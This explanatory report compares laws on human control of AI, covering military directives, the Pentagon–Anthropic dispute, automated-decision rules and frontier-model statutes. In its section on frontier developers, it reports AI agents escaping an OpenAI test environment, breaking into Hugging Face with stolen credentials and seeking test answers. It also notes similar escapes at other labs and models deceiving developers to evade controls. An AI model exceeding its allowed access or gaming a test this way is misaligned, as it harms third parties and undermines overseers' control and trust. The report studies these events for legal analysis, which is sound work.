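The American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles are exempt. The directive's stated purpose is safety, specifically reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The department's ethical principles address accountability by requiring personnel to use judgement and care "while remaining responsible" for AI. The directive cites no doctrine of attribution, but it places the duty to obey the law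 of war on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, much as the 1977 treaty does.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further action by its operator, so "human judgment" does not require a person to approve each strike. A person can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to deploy the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the ambiguous wording of 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been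 very significant.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. It aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a passage quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, who fears that the department will cut testing and weaken human judgement. The reason given is now military need. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The department must by law tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days.

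The directive covers weapons but not software that only suggests targets to people. CSIS would treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Gallego has also asked how the new version will guard against risks from AI targeting recommendations, as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. The House of Representatives' defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

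The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, connects control with responsibility more directly. Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that emphasises human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility" while urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind other provisions, gave a moral reason: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what the human judgement would look like. Neither bill appears to have become law.

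The British wording is just as flexible. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that human involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry's reason for human involvement has more to do with attribution than the American one does, because one of its principles requires clear human responsibility for AI systems so that someone is accountable for the outcomes.

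China's position is less strict than it sounds. In its 2022 paper, China describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, so a drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order would be acceptable. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate killing. However, China says that humans must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time, which the American directive does not require of every weapon. China has published no military regulation comparable to the directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether its forces follow this rule.

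The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security is the member states' responsibility and international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The restriction on the European Defence Fund still affects companies that want EU money, but a member state can pay for the same weapon itself.

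After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the United States and China both announced that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president who had five minutes to act on a false warning from an AI system would still satisfy it. American policy since 2022 goes further and keeps a human involved in every action critical to informing the decision, which would include assessing a warning of attack.

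### No treaty from Geneva

Parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules that could stop machines from killing without human control or accountability. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

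The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian objections. Activists also blamed the United States. States will now work on an instrument that may not be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", and the outcome keeps the military powers in the talks. Until 2028 the 2019 principles remain the parties' main common text on human responsibility.

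### A developer's limits on military use

The talks concerned control by soldiers and states, while the dispute in Washington has been over whether a developer may keep some control for itself. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024 under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

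Anthropic's objection concerning weapons was about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough, and he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree, threatening to designate it a supply chain risk or compel its services under a law for essential industries. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody outside the department knows of Claude being used in an autonomous weapon.

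The two courts that reviewed the designation reached opposite results under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the usage policy was only a contract term and that Anthropic could not access or change Claude after the department installed it.

On 25 September a federal appeal court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought Anthropic might "manipulate" future versions, which the department would need, so that they refused military tasks. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception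 and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority in effect attributed any refusal by a future Claude to the company that trains it. The Munich judges reasoned similarly about lyrics in the OpenAI case, and the Yuyao court about obscene pictures, but those courts were assigning liability for past events, while the Washington judges were assessing a risk.

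Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued for the government that operational control belongs to the president and Hegseth's department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). That is a strong objection to a supplier that could switch off its software during a battle. It is weaker against a contractual restriction, because the department could have rejected the terms and bought from one of the many other vendors Hegseth mentioned. The appeal court's concern about retraining is harder to dismiss, but it applies to any developer whose models the military updates.

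The designation remains in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

### Rejecting a job applicant

Civilian rules on human control mostly concern decisions about individuals. Suppose the hardware shop uses software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and the manager rejects everyone below 60 without opening their files.

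In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. When the European Commission drafted the forerunner of this rule in 1992, it was concerned with accountability, warning that people may give a machine's apparently objective result too much weight, "thus abdicating" their own responsibilities.

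In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied such a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A ruling for the agency would have left a gap in the applicant's protection, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. By the same reasoning, the company that scored the shop's applicants may have made the decision. Judge Lin's early ruling against Workday is similar, although she relied on the law of agency.

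Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The shop, as deployer, must choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority.

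The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It cites no doctrine of attribution and does not make the overseer liable for errors. It will not apply to recruitment software until December 2027 because it was postponed this year.

The UK used to have the GDPR's rule but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Ministers wanted to make automation easier, mainly for economic reasons. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since February 2026, businesses may take most such decisions if they inform the person, let her respond and contest the result, and give her access to a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The manager who never opens a file has probably not been meaningfully involved, so rejected applicants could demand these safeguards.

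An older British statute comes closer to a rule of attribution. The Social Security Act 1998 allows the minister's decisions on benefits to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", which connects every decision to an official.

Chinese rules state the link between control and responsibility most explicitly. Ethical norms issued by a government expert committee in 2021 call for AI to stay under human control and hold humans ultimately responsible. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but never decide a case, and that judicial responsibility rests with the person who gives judgment. Health regulators have likewise barred AI software from replacing doctors in online consultations. The 2021 norms are not binding law, so the shop's applicant would have a stronger claim under China's Personal Information Protection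 Law, which lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them and refuse it if it was made by automation alone.

The United States has no general rule on human control over high-stakes decisions. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will cover hiring by sufficiently large businesses. They treat a human as involved only if that person can interpret the system's output, considers it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Another California law allows only doctors and other licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a risk score in sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence.

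Many of these rules weaken or stop applying once a person takes part, which gives businesses a reason to add a token reviewer. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers there and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer may conclude that its staff still make the decisions.

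### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Human control prevents harm only if people notice when the machine is wrong, and experiments suggest that they often do not. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced also fell, from 82 to 46 per cent, so lack of expertise cannot explain the whole effect.

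A better system can make human review worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters algorithms of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Those with the better algorithm made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one because they put in less effort. Uber's safety driver in Arizona faced a similar difficulty.

Other results are more favourable. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people helped by AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a human reviewer therefore tends to help where people are better than the machine at the task, but may do harm where the machine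 is better, because the reviewer will overrule some correct answers.

Weapons crews also have very little time to decide. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as a missile. The soldiers could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide, and the British inquiry found that their training had taught them to trust the system. The US military says that humans make the final decisions on targets in the war with Iran. The value of that assurance depends on how much time those people have and what they can check besides the system's output.

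The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most people cannot do what those policies expect of them. He would bar an agency from using an algorithm until it had shown by testing that its reviewers catch errors.

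## What developers of the most capable models must answer for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws on these models, like Ben Green's proposal for government algorithms, require precautions before anything goes wrong, but they place the duty on developers. An attack in July 2026 was an early test of these laws.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a closed environment when AI agents running on them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly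 two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, apparently looking for the answers to the test. No report mentions an injury.

### Harm and precautions

Most claims against developers so far began with harm. A family suing over a suicide has to connect the death to the chatbot, and the company can dispute every step. A developer can breach a duty to take precautions without causing any harm, just as a driver breaks the law by driving on bald tyres even if she arrives safely.

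Such a duty makes attribution much easier. If a developer had to test a model or publish a safety plan and did not, the omission is its own, and nobody needs to decide whose act the model's output was. But following the procedure may not prevent harm, and a company may break the rules by producing a document late, even if the delay endangers nobody. Fines go to the state, so an injured person still has to sue for compensation. In the EU, a breach of a safety rule can help that person prove a defect.

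### What California's law missed

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January, Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. Outsiders often have to guess who is covered, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used.

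A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The law uses this comparison with a human only to describe a risk that the developer must manage, so it does not require finding a person who intended the crime, which is the obstacle in Florida's murder investigation.

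Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report any critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, which can be death, injury or the damage that makes a risk catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. The fourth kind fits the attack best, since OpenAI was testing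 for hacking and not for deception, but the state would have had to prove the increase in risk.

Legislators chose this threshold late in the process. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. Wiener's stricter rule was better, because a law meant to catch danger early should count near misses.

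OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but now agrees at least in part. In August it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), doubts that smaller competitors could absorb the cost as easily. His doubt is a fair warning about OpenAI's motives but a weaker objection to the amendment, which could apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

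The attack may still have involved a breach of SB 53, because a developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. A developer that ignored its own framework during a test would break the law even if nobody was hurt. In a separate case, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control. If the accusation is true, the failure to publish them would itself be a violation. The maximum penalty is one million dollars (BillTrack50, 2025), which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

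### The state's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under much older laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes.

The complaint is mostly about attribution. It calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and deliberately left out the safeguards it puts in its public products. It says OpenAI then tested the models in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. These allegations all concern the company's own decisions or failures, so the state does not need to attribute any agent's intention to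 OpenAI. AB 316 would in any case bar OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously.

The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. Florida's suit takes the same approach. According to Xinhua, California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 incidents. The gap between those figures matters more to the deception claim than to the nuisance claim.

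Boone reports that OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. A problem that widespread may be hard to solve, but it also makes an escape easier to foresee. The state wants the court to order safer practices and to take any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks 2,500 dollars for each violation by each defendant. The total could exceed SB 53's penalty if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done. No court has yet tested these allegations.

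SB 53's findings cite the need for evidence, public trust and early warning as reasons for the law, but not attribution. They mention accountability, but as a benefit of transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma behind the law. Acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose enough for the state to check.

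### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version follows California's law closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and adopts the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also made the maximum penalties ten times smaller. A first violation can now cost a developer 1 million dollars at most, and a later one 3 million.

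The main difference is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, under which the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from discovery. A company that investigates slowly could therefore delay its report in New York without missing the deadline.

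A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That could help New York close gaps without new legislation. The office will share enforcement with the attorney general, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.

### Orders and promises in Washington

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has a central role. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes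 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promised that government would partner with innovators and "not stifle them".

The government also used a binding power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An analysis published by Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

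A developer cannot easily prepare for this system, because the administration has not published its testing framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for it in September, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. In early November the administration was still refusing to release it. SB 53's terms are public, but its weakness is that it gives the state no power to stop a release.

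On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

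The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the Hugging Face attack better than SB 53's definition of an incident does.

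Companies face no penalty for missing the dates, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Although the promise is voluntary, a state could sue a signatory for deception if it advertised audits and never commissioned any, much as California has sued over OpenAI's claims about testing.

### The EU's systemic-risk models

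The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All of them must, for example, document the model and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source releases. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold.

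The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on a model by the time it reaches the market.

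Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign this code, which is separate from the 2026 code on labelling. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which still binds the company.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It may demand documents, examine a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The fault concerns the company's precautions, so the Commission need not prove that anyone intended what the model did. It does not appear to have imposed such a fine yet.

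It is unclear whether the Act would have covered OpenAI's test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. However, the Commission's guidelines treat later versions developed from the same large training run as one model. If the agents ran on a modified version of a model already sold in Europe, the Act's duties probably applied. If they ran on an entirely new model, the EU may have the same gap as California.

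The Act's preamble justifies duties on these developers partly on the ground that other companies build on their models and need to understand them. The Commission addressed attribution more plainly in its 2022 reasons for proposing the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. It warned that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI could make it hard for victims to identify the liable person.

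### Content first in China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a developer to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering a service that could influence public opinion. In practice the authorities also test the model before they approve it. AlienChat's developers skipped both the assessment and the filing, and the trial court held this against them.

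The assessment is mainly about content. The technical standard behind it sorts the risks into five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It requires the developer to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. The second limit sensibly prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Neither figure measures whether the model can break out of a test environment.

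The measures also exclude research and development that offers no service to the public, so an attack by an unreleased model would fall outside them. The developer would still have to obey the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendments raised the maximum fine for failing to protect a network to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars) when the consequences are most serious. They also added an article on AI that commits the state to support research and strengthen risk monitoring but gives developers no specific duties.

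China addresses catastrophic AI risk mainly in guidance. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document issued in September 2025 under the internet regulator's direction, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Two groups of scholars published draft AI laws that year, but no official draft of a general AI law appears to be public.

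The stated purposes of the 2023 measures are healthy development, national security, the public interest and the protection of people's rights. The measures make the provider responsible as the producer of generated content, which settles much of the question of attribution, though they do not mention difficulty in attributing what a model generates.

### Britain's voluntary tests

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before and after release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It cannot demand access to a model or stop a launch. At a summit the UK co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks and not to release models whose risks they could not keep within limits.

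The UK government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but it does not appear to have published a bill. In 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority, without government support.

Existing law would do little about an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised access only if the offender intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge.

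The United Kingdom is the only one of the four without a frontier law, but its previous government made one of the clearest arguments for such a law on grounds of attribution. In its February 2024 response to a consultation, that government observed that existing law mostly applies to the organisations that deploy AI, which may be badly placed to find or reduce risks inside the model. It suggested that duties on developers might therefore work better.

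### If a patient had died

Suppose the agents had instead disabled a hospital's computers for a few hours and a patient had died. The model is already on sale, and its developer is large enough to meet every threshold.

| Place | Whom the developer must tell | Largest fine for breaking the AI or cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | 1 million dollars per violation |
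| New York, from January 2027 | The state within 72 hours | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |
| EU | AI Office; the code allows ten days for a death, five for a serious cyberattack and two for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros |
| China | Internet regulator within four hours, if the incident also seriously affected the developer's own network | 10 million yuan |
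| UK | Nobody under AI-specific rules | None |

The duty to report again requires developers to decide what caused the harm. California's law covers a loss of control "causing death", so the developer has to judge whether its agents or the hospital's missing backups caused the patient's death. A company's lawyers may prefer to blame the backups. The EU definition is wider because it includes incidents that lead indirectly to a death.

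The patient's family would get little from the report. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals. The secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, but the family might have to sue the developer before learning what it had told the state.
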